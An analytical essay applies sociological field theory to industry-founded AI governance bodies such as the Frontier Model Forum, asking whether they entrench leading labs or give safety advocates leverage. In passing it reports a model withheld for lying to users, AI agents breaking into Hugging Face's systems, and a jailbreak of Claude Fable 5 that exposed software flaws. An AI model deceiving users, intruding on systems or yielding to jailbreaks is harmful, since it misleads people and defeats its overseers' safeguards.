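# Industry-created AI governance bodies: do they protect the leading labs or give safety advocates leverage?

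## What field theory claims about governance units, and the AI bodies it may describe

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have founded organisations and signed public promises to govern their own work. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (an organisation that AI companies found and fund to set or share safety practices). In the same month seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Those commitments were a pledge, a public promise that no law requires a company to keep. More industry bodies and pledges followed, and in late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new standards body.

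Such arrangements can give safety advocates leverage, protect the leading labs, or do both. If a company publicly promises to test a model before release, an employee, a journalist or a legislator can hold it to that promise. Safety advocates are the people inside and outside the labs who want stronger limits on dangerous AI development than the labs would choose. They gain leverage if they can use the promise to make a lab do something for safety that it would not otherwise have done. But an organisation that the leading labs founded and pay for may also entrench those labs, making their position or their preferred rules harder to change. It may do this by turning their existing practices into the standard for everyone and by representing the industry before lawmakers.

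A theory from sociology gives a reason to expect entrenchment. Neil Fligstein of the University of California, Berkeley, and Doug McAdam of Stanford University began to develop it in the late 1980s, when McAdam was writing about the civil rights movement and Fligstein about the large corporation, and they concluded that they were working on the same problem. They published a short version as an article, *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), and the full version as a book, *A Theory of Fields* (2012), both before any of the AI bodies existed.

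### Fields, incumbents and challengers

The theory's basic unit is the strategic action field, an arena in which actors watch one another, share an idea of what is at stake and compete for position under common rules. The actors may be people, firms, churches or government offices. Fields sit inside one another. For example, a division competes for money within a firm, and the firm competes within an industry.

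The boundaries of a field depend on the issue, and organisations do not form a field just because they are similar. Fligstein and McAdam point out that the roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each college measures itself against a much smaller set of peers. If Congress threatened the tax status of all these colleges, they would form a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

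Members of a settled field agree on what they are competing over, how much power each of them has, and which actions are legitimate. They don't have to think the rewards are divided fairly, and they interpret each other's actions differently depending on their position in the field.

Incumbents are the actors with the most influence in a field, and its rules tend to reflect their interests. Savings and loan banks were the incumbents in American home lending from 1945 until the mid-1970s. A federal rule capped the interest they paid on deposits, and they lent the money out at a higher fixed rate, so their profit was safe as long as the gap lasted. Challengers have less influence and accept the rules for now, though they may have a different view of how the field should work. They seldom revolt, because a failed revolt could ruin them. Many look for a niche that the incumbents do not want.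 In the 1990s, for example, small American breweries brewed and sold beer on the same premises, and the big producers largely ignored them.

A settlement is the working agreement on a field's rules and ranks, and it holds until somebody contests it. The two American baseball leagues had one by 1903, under which the businessmen who owned the teams honoured each other's contracts with players. A rival league sued them as a monopoly in 1915, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1922 that antitrust law did not apply to baseball. The arrangement lasted until players won the right to change teams in the 1970s. Fligstein and McAdam argue that governments tend to ratify the arrangements of stable fields, and they see the ruling as an example.

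Settlements normally break because of shocks from outside the field. Newcomers may invade, a neighbouring field on which it depends may change, or a war or depression may unsettle everything at once. American arms makers felt a shock from a neighbouring field when the Cold War ended. Military spending fell, and the Pentagon, their largest customer, pushed them to merge until three big contractors remained.

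A shock becomes a crisis only when somebody sees in it a threat or an opportunity, gets an organisation behind the cause and then acts in a way that the old rules ruled out. Police in the American South had arrested many black people for offences like Rosa Parks's before they arrested her on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955. This time local civil rights leaders saw an opportunity. They persuaded most of the city's black ministers to call for protest from the pulpit, and they launched a boycott of the buses. In the period that follows such a step, which Fligstein and McAdam call an episode of contention, nobody is sure of the rules or the ranks, and all sides keep fighting over them.

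### The claim about governance units

Many fields also contain an internal governance unit, a body that oversees the field's rules and routine operation. Trade associations are the most common example. Others are the accrediting bodies of American universities, the rating agencies of the bond market and the commissioner's office of a professional sport. A government agency with authority over the field is not a governance unit, because it is outside the field.

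Fligstein and McAdam argue that, whatever reasons the founders give, governance units are "generally there not to serve as neutral arbiters" between incumbents and challengers but "to reinforce the dominant perspective and guard the interests of the incumbents". Their earlier article makes a slightly softer claim, that such units can "ordinarily" be expected to be "defenders of the status quo".

"Generally" and "ordinarily" describe a tendency across many organisations, which does not establish in advance what any particular AI body does. Nor would one body that served challengers refute the claim. The two sociologists also make a stronger claim, that virtually all such units bear the imprint of the most powerful incumbents. But a body that bears this imprint does not necessarily serve the incumbents, since it can carry its founders' ideas and still rule against them.

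Fligstein and McAdam also describe an exception in the book. Governments sometimes impose a unit on a field, typically to curb one or more incumbents, and such a unit acts as a neutral arbiter "at least initially". More often a field's own members create the unit, either when the field is young or in trouble. Challengers may help, since a crisis threatens them too.

The claim also covers governance units with a universal mission. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) officially exist to benefit the whole world, but by an informal norm an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF. Fligstein and McAdam say both institutions often protect private lenders while living standards fall in poorer countries.

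### How a unit's ordinary work could favour incumbents

A governance unit's most obvious duty is to make sure members follow the rules. Even fair enforcement may help incumbents. Fligstein and McAdam argue that if incumbents wrote the rules, enforcing them will generally preserve arrangements that suit incumbents. Units that certify members also decide who gets in. If an AI safety standard required every developer to keep a large testing team, then even if it were applied equally, a small competitor might find the cost ruinous while a leading lab might already have such a team.

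Until a field has a governance unit, its strongest members have to run it themselves. A unit takes over that work, which saves them time. It also distances them from decisions, a benefit the two sociologists do not spell out. A decision that looks self-serving when a dominant firm announces it can look like routine procedure when a secretariat does.

The mere existence of the unit also helps make the rules seem natural. Fligstein and McAdam write that it lends the field an appearance of order, rationality and equity. A challenger must then show first that the rule is a choice somebody made, and then that a different choice would be better.

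Information works in a similar way. Many units collect facts about the field and publish them in a standard form that both incumbents and challengers use. Whoever picks the measure helps decide which firms look sound. In the 2000s, the rating agencies gave their top grade to many bonds built from American home loans, which helped make those bonds look like a safe investment with a high return. A critic who distrusts the standard figures has to produce rival ones, probably with less money and less access.

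According to Fligstein and McAdam, the heads of national trade associations typically spend far more time lobbying legislators, drafting bills and talking to their counterparts abroad than dealing with their own members. Years of such contact give the field allies in government, and incumbents can call on them when they run into trouble. Challengers tend to have fewer such ties.

This work does not necessarily favour incumbents. Published figures can embarrass a dominant firm, and a unit's contacts in government are useful to whoever directs the unit. The claim that governance units favour incumbents therefore also assumes that incumbents control them, and Fligstein and McAdam do not treat that control as permanent. They observe that battles over governance units are almost always part of a major episode of contention, which suggests that it matters who runs them.

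### What the units do in a crisis

Incumbents who face a crisis first try what has worked before. Fligstein and McAdam expect them to enlist the governance unit and their allies in government, either to restore the old settlement or to build a new one that preserves as much of their advantage as possible. The unit is a conservative force that adds to stability in the short or medium term, but Fligstein and McAdam do not think it can withstand very serious pressure.

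Fligstein and McAdam describe three ways in which most crises end. In the first, incumbents restore order themselves by mobilising the governance unit, putting pressure on challengers and perhaps making concessions to a few, or even admitting them to the ruling coalition. In the second, a powerful outsider, most often the state, steps in and sets conditions, which may include rebuilding the governance unit or promoting a challenger to incumbent. In the third and rarest, the crisis transforms who holds power and the ideas they rule by. This is more likely when the shock is unusually strong, when incumbents or their allies change sides, or when nearly all the challengers unite.

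Concessions make the theory hard to test. A governance unit that refuses challengers everything fits the claim, but so does one that gives them something, since supporters of the theory can call the concession co-optation. A useful test has to specify beforehand what would count against the claim, such as a rule that takes away something the incumbents wanted to keep and that outlasts the crisis in which they agreed to it.

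### How far the evidence goes

Fligstein and McAdam offer little evidence for the claim. They name many kinds of governance unit, describe what the units do and assert whom they serve, but they do not sample these units or count decisions for and against incumbents. The article's sixteen numbered propositions cover how fields emerge, hold together and break down, and none is about governance units.

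The book contains two long case histories, one of the conflict over race in the United States from 1932 to 1980 and one of mortgage securitisation (turning home loans into bonds) from 1969 to 2011. Fligstein and McAdam want to show that one set of concepts can describe two very different fields, and they say the comparison is "not a theory testing exercise".

The mortgage case is awkward support for the claim about governance units. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies, appear in it as the market's internal governance from the mid-1980s onward. But the federal government had set up such companies to widen home ownership, so they are closer to the exception for units that the state imposes than to the rule.

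The rating agencies are also an awkward case because, after years as a governance unit that was useful to incumbents, they hurt those incumbents badly by doing their normal job late. By 2007 more borrowers had lost their homes than the ratings allowed for, and the agencies downgraded the bonds. Prices dropped, and banks that had borrowed to buy the bonds had to repay their loans or put up more capital. Most could not raise enough, and by the spring of 2008 banks such as Bear Stearns were failing.

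The claim is best taken as an informed expectation from two scholars who had looked at many fields. It is a reason to examine an AI body closely, but a poor substitute for doing so.

### Goldstone and Useem's objections

The year after the article appeared, two other sociologists, Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem, published a criticism of it in the same journal. Their reply, *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2012), praised the theory's ambition but disputed several parts of it, including the claim about governance units. Goldstone and Useem allowed that the claim may be accurate for traditional and authoritarian fields. In a field designed to be democratic, however, they argued that the governing unit is there to protect average and weaker members from the strong. Privileged groups form even in democratic organisations, as the sociologist Robert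 Michels argued long ago in his "iron law of oligarchy". Goldstone and Useem therefore think the main contest in such a field is over the unit itself, which the majority tries to keep and the privileged try to take over.

The democratic exception is a serious objection only where challengers have some formal power, so how far it applies to an AI industry body depends on who can vote in it. Goldstone and Useem contrast a democracy, whose citizens can remove a leader, with a business firm, whose workers can only leave. A body in which only companies can vote looks more like the firm. Safety advocates may advise or denounce it, but they cannot dismiss its board.

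A second objection is that governing units can be independent of elites. States have their own agendas on revenue and responsibilities, and these often clash with what elites want. This only partly applies to Fligstein and McAdam's claim, which covers only units inside the field, because they place the state outside it. A similar point applies to trade associations, whose staff can also acquire aims that members do not share. Goldstone and Useem add that every governance unit needs a constant supply of money and people. In an industry body the money comes from the companies, which limits how far the staff can pursue their own aims.

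Goldstone and Useem also argue that incumbents do more than defend the status quo. Toyota's leaders reshaped labour rules and factory operations to compete with General Motors, and Mikhail Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet Union well before any challenger had made an impact. Goldstone and Useem claim that incumbents start social change more often than challengers do, which a handful of examples cannot establish. The examples do show that change is a poor measure of whom a governance body serves. A leading lab may want new rules for its own reasons, so a body that delivers them has not necessarily helped the lab's critics.

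Goldstone and Useem seem to overstate the charge in their title, that the theory leaves out values. They write that Fligstein and McAdam's article "neglect[s] the subjective elements entirely", by which they mean norms, values and identity. But the article discusses shared meanings and collective identities throughout, and in their book Fligstein and McAdam insist that people join collective projects for meaning and membership as well as for material gain. The charge does hold more narrowly for governance units, because Fligstein and McAdam infer whom a unit serves from the power of the incumbents and give little weight to the convictions of the people who work there. If the staff of an AI body believe that the systems under their rules are dangerous, that belief might change what the body does.

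### Bodies, pledges and how well the theory fits them

An industry body with members, staff and a budget is close to what the theory describes. The theory fits a pledge less directly, because a pledge is a set of rules without an organisation. It has no staff to gather information, visit legislators or relieve others of the work of running the field. A pledge can still record incumbents' practices as the normal way to behave, and in that respect it is more like part of a settlement than a governance unit.

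One story in the book bears on whether a text of this kind can bind anyone. When Fligstein and McAdam joined the sociology department at the University of Arizona, they heard colleagues appeal to "the constitution" and took a while to realise that this was not the American one. Members of the department had written their own to restrain an autocratic head. It had no legal standing, and the university still considered the head to be in full control, but the department lived by it. Someone brought a copy to every faculty meeting, a committee amended it each year, and a parliamentarian interpreted it when tempers rose. A promise without legal force can evidently govern behaviour when people keep invoking it, but it is much more doubtful that it would if nobody brought it up.

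Governments convened some of the AI pledges, but these fit the exception for units that a state imposes badly, because a company can decline a voluntary pledge. The table lists the main bodies and pledges by date.

| Date | Name | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Partnership on AI | Industry body | Large technology companies; non-profit groups also belong |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Pledge | Seven AI companies, at the Biden administration's request |
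| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Pledge | Sixteen AI companies, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge | Six technology companies, with President Trump |
| Planned in late 2026 | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Industry body, still a plan | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |

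## Choosing the field, naming the challengers and setting the tests

The verdict on an AI governance body depends on the field used to judge it, because the incumbents and challengers differ from field to field. OpenAI is an incumbent in the market for AI models, where its challengers are smaller companies. In a dispute over whether safety or speed should come first in AI research, the challengers may include some of OpenAI's employees.

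Fligstein and McAdam count groups as members of a field only if they routinely take each other into account. This usually excludes suppliers, even those the members depend on. By this rule, Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, falls outside the market for AI models. But it is part of the contest over AI policy, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes new regulation.

### One testing standard in three fields

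Suppose an industry body adopted a standard for frontier models, the most capable ones. Before a member could release such a model, outside evaluators would have to test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the member would have to fix any faults they found.

In the market for frontier models, the incumbents are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The challengers are smaller companies and open-weight developers, who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. If a round of tests cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.025 per cent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion a year and 10 per cent for a company with $50 million. Open-weight developers would have a further problem if the standard required them to withdraw models later found to be faulty, because they can't recall the copies. The standard would therefore favour the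 incumbents unless it exempted less capable models, in which case the leading labs would bear most of the cost.

In AI research, people compete over which projects get staff and computing power and over who may delay a release. The incumbents prioritize more capable models, and the challengers want safety to come first. In this field, the same standard could constrain the labs, because a safety team that used to lose arguments about release dates could point to a test the model had failed.

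The standard could also narrow what the challengers ask for. Schneiberg and Lounsbury, in *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Institutions and Organizations*, describe this happening to American consumer groups. Some wanted to combine consumer advocacy with support for trade unions, while others cared only about the consumer. The narrower programme won, and impartial product testing became the norm. An AI standard might likewise make model testing the norm and push aside the question of whether to build the models.

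In AI policy, companies and campaigners compete to influence what governments do. The challengers are civil-society groups, smaller firms and companies that deploy AI in their own products. The standard could help either the labs or their challengers. The labs could tell legislators that they already test their models and a law is unnecessary, or a civil-society group could argue that the law should require everyone to do what the leading labs say they already do.

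Any verdict therefore has to be specific to a field, such as the AI market or AI policy. It also has to distinguish safety advocates from other challengers, since an open-weight developer and a campaigner for stricter limits are both challengers in AI policy but may want opposite things. If an industry body's standard drove the developer out of business, that would be evidence that the leading labs were entrenched in the market, but it would not show that safety advocates had lost.

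AI policy is also far from settled. Fligstein and McAdam expect a new field to become hierarchical when its members start with very unequal resources, but they say poorer groups can sometimes band together and beat richer ones while the rules are still unsettled. Such an alliance may have begun to form in 2026. On the podcast ChinaTalk that September, the writer Jasmine Sun said that safety advocates had joined forces with a public already angry about data centres. She credited the July hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's systems. She had been unsure the two groups would ever unite, because many on the left saw safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. The alliance may be shallow. Sun doubted that AI would be among anyone's top five voting issues, and Nathan Lambert, another guest, questioned whether the public cared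 about the hack at all.

### What settlement do the incumbents want?

One hypothesis is that the incumbents want a settlement in which the leading private labs keep building more capable models, under safety practices the labs largely write. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI fits this well. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies intend to create it without government oversight.

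Their public statements fit less well. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government. He said it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, asked the government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

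The incumbents also disagree about slowing down. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary of the month by the London law firm Fladgate, lists Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Meta wants each company to take responsibility for the safety of its own products.

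Meta's dissent weakens the hypothesis less than it might seem to, because under Meta's approach private labs would still build under practices they wrote, with each lab writing its own. Goldstone and Useem point out that elites often fight each other for control of governing units, so a quarrel between Meta and the other three labs is weak evidence of whether the three labs' body would help challengers.

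The labs' requests for legislation are better evidence against the hypothesis, because a regulator could impose rules that the labs had not written. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the labs wanted federal oversight first and planned their own body afterwards. Perhaps that body was their second choice, since President Trump was dismissing safety warnings as a "hoax" and a federal regulator looked unlikely. Or perhaps the labs found it easy to ask for a regulator because nobody expected them to get one.

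The test is what the labs do when somebody else drafts the law. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom of California told a group of experts to recommend, within two months, how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. If a leading lab backed a proposal that it had not written and that let officials block a release, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. For now it is safer to hold a weaker version, that the leading labs agree they should keep building but disagree about whether to coordinate and how far the law should bind them.

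### Safety advocates who work for incumbents

Safety advocates employed by a leading lab are hard to classify. They belong to a market incumbent whose success funds their salaries, but they may be challengers in research if they want limits that their managers resist. Schneiberg and Lounsbury distinguish between movements that press on institutions from outside and movements that work within them, but they say the line is often blurred, partly because outsiders can set off change inside an organisation. Anthropic has blurred it further by promising third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its work.

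Asking what a person wanted the lab to do, and what the lab would have done anyway, is more useful than looking at their job title. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it was good at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". An outsider can't tell from the announcement whether her team had leverage. It did if other managers wanted to release the model and the team stopped them. If everyone agreed, she was only announcing the company's decision.

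Amodei is harder to classify because he runs Anthropic, an incumbent, and wants the whole industry to slow down. If Anthropic slows because he decides it should, no safety advocate has gained leverage over its leadership. He would gain leverage over OpenAI if his campaign made it slow down, and he would also hold back a competitor.

An industry body could strengthen employees like these by giving them a common rule to cite and contacts at other labs who face the same argument. It could also weaken them if complaints that would have reached the public went to a committee instead.

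### Five tests

The tests in the table apply to any industry body or pledge. "Forestalling", in the third row, means using voluntary action to make a law less likely or weaker.

| Test | Entrenchment | Leverage | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The founding labs hold the votes and can block any rule they dislike. | People whom the labs cannot remove can pass a rule over the labs' objections. | Nobody needs to control it, because it decides nothing. |
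| What does it demand, and do members comply? | The rules describe what the founders already do, and others have to copy them. | A member gives up something it wanted to keep, and goes on complying when that is costly. | The wording is so vague that any conduct fits, or members break the rules and nothing happens. |
| What does it do to legislation? | Legislators drop or weaken a bill because the body exists (forestalling), or enact the founders' rules unchanged. | Legislators turn a promise into a duty, or use it as the starting point for a stricter law. | Legislators do what they would have done anyway. |
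| Can safety advocates use it? | Those who take part lose the freedom to criticise, or the labs cite their presence to answer critics. | Advocates use its information or a broken promise to change a lab's decision. | Advocates cite it and the labs carry on as before. |
| What does it do to competitors? | Smaller or open-weight developers bear heavy costs that bring little extra safety. | Competitors add safeguards they would have skipped, at a cost they can bear. | Competitors ignore it and lose nothing. |

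One test can show that a body entrenches the labs while another shows that it gives advocates leverage, and averaging the results would hide this. The tests also don't carry equal weight. Who controls a body is often the easiest question to answer, because a charter or a list of directors may be public, but the answer establishes only what the founders could do. The second and fourth tests come closest to measuring leverage directly. To pass either, a body needs at least one decision in which a lab took a safety measure it had not wanted to take.

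Under the third test, whether a new law counts as a win for safety advocates depends partly on who drafted it and whether it requires more than the labs had already offered. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industry groups, which have more resources than the general public and a greater interest in influencing legislation. The tendency is stronger where technology changes fast and companies know much more than their regulators, and AI is a prime example.

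### Three ways the judgement goes wrong

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission suspects that labs seeking permission to coordinate may want to shut out rivals. He may be right, but a rule's harm to rivals does not prove that motive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using public choice economics, which studies the incentives of the officials, politicians and lobbyists who make regulation, to examine what a rule is likely to achieve rather than what its makers intend. On this view, an industry can capture its regulator without any corruption. An engineer who sincerely fears cyberattacks might write a standard around her own lab's methods because she knows them best, and it would harm a small competitor just as much as if she had meant it to. Motive matters mainly for predicting what labs will do, since founders who care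 about safety are more likely to keep a rule once it starts to hurt them.

Another mistake is to count every concession as co-optation, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Fligstein's *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* describes a bargain in which incumbents keep most of the resources but let challengers survive, and challengers restrain their opposition in return. Anyone who alleges co-optation should therefore show that the critics moderated their opposition after they got their concession. If safety advocates win a testing rule and then campaign just as hard for a stricter one, the labs have gained very little by conceding it.

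If a body punished one of its founders, or published a finding that delayed a founder's release, that would be evidence against the view that such bodies entrench the leading labs. People who think these bodies give safety advocates leverage should also say beforehand what would prove them wrong, including a date by which they would expect a result. Otherwise they can always say that a body which has achieved nothing needs more time.

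The hardest mistake to avoid is judging a body without estimating what would have happened if it didn't exist. If the Standards Authority had existed in September 2026 with a rule against deceptive models, its staff could have claimed credit for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI cancelled the model without the Authority.

An investigator can roughly estimate a body's effect by comparing a lab's practices before and after it joined, or by comparing members with companies that stayed out. Neither comparison isolates that effect, because the companies that join may have already intended to adopt the practices, and a new law or public scandal may change every lab at once. There are too few leading labs to separate these causes statistically. Dated internal plans would be better evidence if they showed that a lab intended to skip a test and changed its mind because of the body,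 but outsiders seldom see them.

It is easier to observe how labs behave under strain. For about two years, most leading labs voluntarily let government institutes test their models before or shortly after release. Then Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Fladgate calls a first for a major model. At least one lab evidently regarded such testing as optional, although the earlier cooperation had looked like compliance with a norm.

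An industry body should also be compared with a realistic alternative. Almost any voluntary body looks like protection for the labs when compared with a well-funded regulator that could block a release, but even a weak one may look useful if the alternative is no oversight. The fair comparison depends on whether legislators were likely to act at the time, which can differ between Congress and California's legislature in the same month.

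## Who controls the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest of the existing AI bodies to what Fligstein and McAdam mean by a governance unit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join a shared forum on safety. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies said the new body would use their technical expertise to "benefit the entire AI ecosystem". Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Nobody seems to have joined since. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director named the same six companies in testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

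### Who can join and who can vote

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. A company must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and agree to take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. To show a track record, it must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing those risks and support outside research. It also needs a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though it can meet this requirement without ever having delayed a model.

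The first criterion could admit a developer a few months behind the leaders, because the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Meta was publishing its main models with open weights when it joined, which gave at least one open-weight developer a vote. Safety advocates outside the companies cannot become members, whatever their expertise, because campaign groups, universities and independent testing organisations do not build or deploy models at scale.

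The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Its first tax filing, for July 2023 to June 2024, is reproduced on the website Siviq and says that the Forum has a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. The board then had five voting directors: the executive director, Chris Meserole, and one representative from each of the four founding companies. The filing lists the four company representatives as independent, but on this form the word means roughly that the Forum did not pay them.

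By the time of the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the board had six members, one from each company. Four of them worked in policy or public affairs:

- Anthropic's head of global affairs
- Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs
- Meta's director of AI policy and governance
- OpenAI's head of national security policy

Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer to the board, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud computing division. No member had a title in safety research. Policy staff can still care about safety, but their jobs mostly involve dealing with governments, and they are probably better at judging how a standard will look to a legislator than whether a test works.

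Neither the filing nor the annual report gives the board's voting threshold. The four founders can outvote Amazon and Meta if a simple majority is enough, while each company has a veto if the board needs unanimity. Either way, nobody outside the companies can pass a rule over their objections, so under the first test the members control the Forum. The executive director is the only person in the filing who might have voted against a company without answering to a member company that employed him, but he works for the board.

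The filing shows that the Forum initially had a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy, so an employee who thought a member was hiding a danger had no written procedure to rely on. The Forum may have adopted one since.

The founders had planned to give outsiders a role. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, published at the launch, they promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. Reuters (2023) reported the same promise that October, when Meserole arrived from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform the Forum's work. By September 2026 that sentence was gone, and the annual report lists no advisory board. The Forum seems never to have created one.

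An advisory board would not have changed who controls the Forum, since advisers have no vote. But it would have let a few outsiders see the Forum's work regularly and given journalists a reason to listen to their objections.

### The members' money

Membership fees pay for the Forum. They came to $2 million in its first year, when the Forum spent just over $1 million, including about $400,000 on staff, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It was barely operating for much of that year, because Meserole started in October 2023 and his first employee in March 2024. Revenue rose to $3 million in fiscal 2025. A flat fee of $500,000, paid first by four companies and then by six, would match the income in both years, but this is only an inference.

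Such a fee is trivial for the members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a company with $200 billion takes in $3 million about every eight minutes. Paying the fee is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about safety. The fee also matters far more to the Forum than to its members. If it is flat and two members left, the Forum would lose a third of its income, while the two companies would hardly notice the savings. The three-year commitment only delays that threat.

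### Reports on safety frameworks

The Forum's main products are reports, an agreement to share information and a scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). The table shows how binding each one is.

| Product | Who may see it | Who may refuse it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue briefs and technical reports | Anyone | Any company, including members | The Forum has announced no penalty |
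| Information-sharing agreement | Members see what other members share | Sharing is voluntary | The Forum has announced no penalty, but other members might share less in return |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | Anyone | Any company, including members | The Forum has announced no penalty |

The Forum's *Publications* list shows 18 briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. The technical reports mostly explain how to write and apply a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. The company identifies severe risks, such as help with a cyberattack, and sets a threshold for each, a level of capability that calls for closer examination or stronger safeguards. It then tests its models and adds safeguards if a model crosses a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. All six members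 have published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

Much of this guidance records what the members already do. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) "outlines current approaches", a brief on security describes how companies currently protect their models, and another on biology reports an emerging consensus in the industry. These records are still useful, because a company new to the work can copy the practices and a critic can point to a member that has fallen behind. But the guidance would entrench the members' methods if it became a standard for everyone. This is realistic, since Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to efforts to write standards and cited a draft American standard for managing frontier AI risks.

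One brief, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts and those they should keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. However, the scheme reflects "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms", so the companies whose models are being tested proposed how much outsiders should learn about the results.

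### Information that stays among the members

All the Frontier Model Forum's members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities are flaws that can defeat a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a chemical weapon or acting autonomously.

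Suppose a researcher at one company finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to produce a nerve agent. She would want to warn the other labs at once, but lawyers may worry because sharing confidential information with competitors can break antitrust law. The agreement gives the companies legal protections and a secure way to pass on the warning, but it doesn't require her employer to use them.

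The Forum's original mandate, repeated on its *FMF Information Sharing* page, was to set up a channel between industry, civil society and government, but the agreement restricts sharing to members. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and would add other channels to governments and interested groups as needed.

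The same update reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, and that this supported their efforts to make models safer. It gives no figures and no example of a model that a company changed as a result, so outsiders cannot check whether the exchange works. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, makes a similar complaint that the full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum enforces it, if at all. The commenter was still glad that the Forum exists. A lab's lawyers might let it share with other labs safety research that they would never let it publish.

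The channel also does not replace reporting incidents to a government, because a member can share a flaw with five competitors without telling any regulator. The Frontier Model Forum itself distinguished such sharing from incident reporting in a May 2026 brief. In incident reporting, a company typically notifies an authority within a set time.

The members have also found a commercial use for the Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies use it to share information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs in violation of the owner's terms of service. US officials have estimated that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google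 team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

Meserole presented distillation to Congress as a safety problem, because a distilled copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it if the copier releases it openly. His argument is sound, but the labs would have wanted to stop the copying even if it posed no safety risk. Their cooperation against it is therefore poor evidence that the Forum can make them do anything they don't want to do.

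The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which sets it apart from the trade associations that Fligstein and McAdam describe. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, but he did advise policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's, rather than build entirely new ones. He argued that trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than new institutions. That may be true, but it is also the advice one would expect from the head of a governance unit, since the companies might not control a new public channel.

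### The jailbreak scale and the dispute over Fable

In June 2026, two Forum members became involved in a dispute that the Forum's agreement might have been expected to handle. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model that government testers had reportedly examined beforehand. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Amazon researchers soon got the model to disclose flaws in some software code, and Amazon told Anthropic. An independent security expert thought the findings were minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised them on a call with officials. The White House became alarmed, and Fable went off the market. A week later, outsiders still didn't know how severe the jailbreak was, or whether it was a jailbreak at all.

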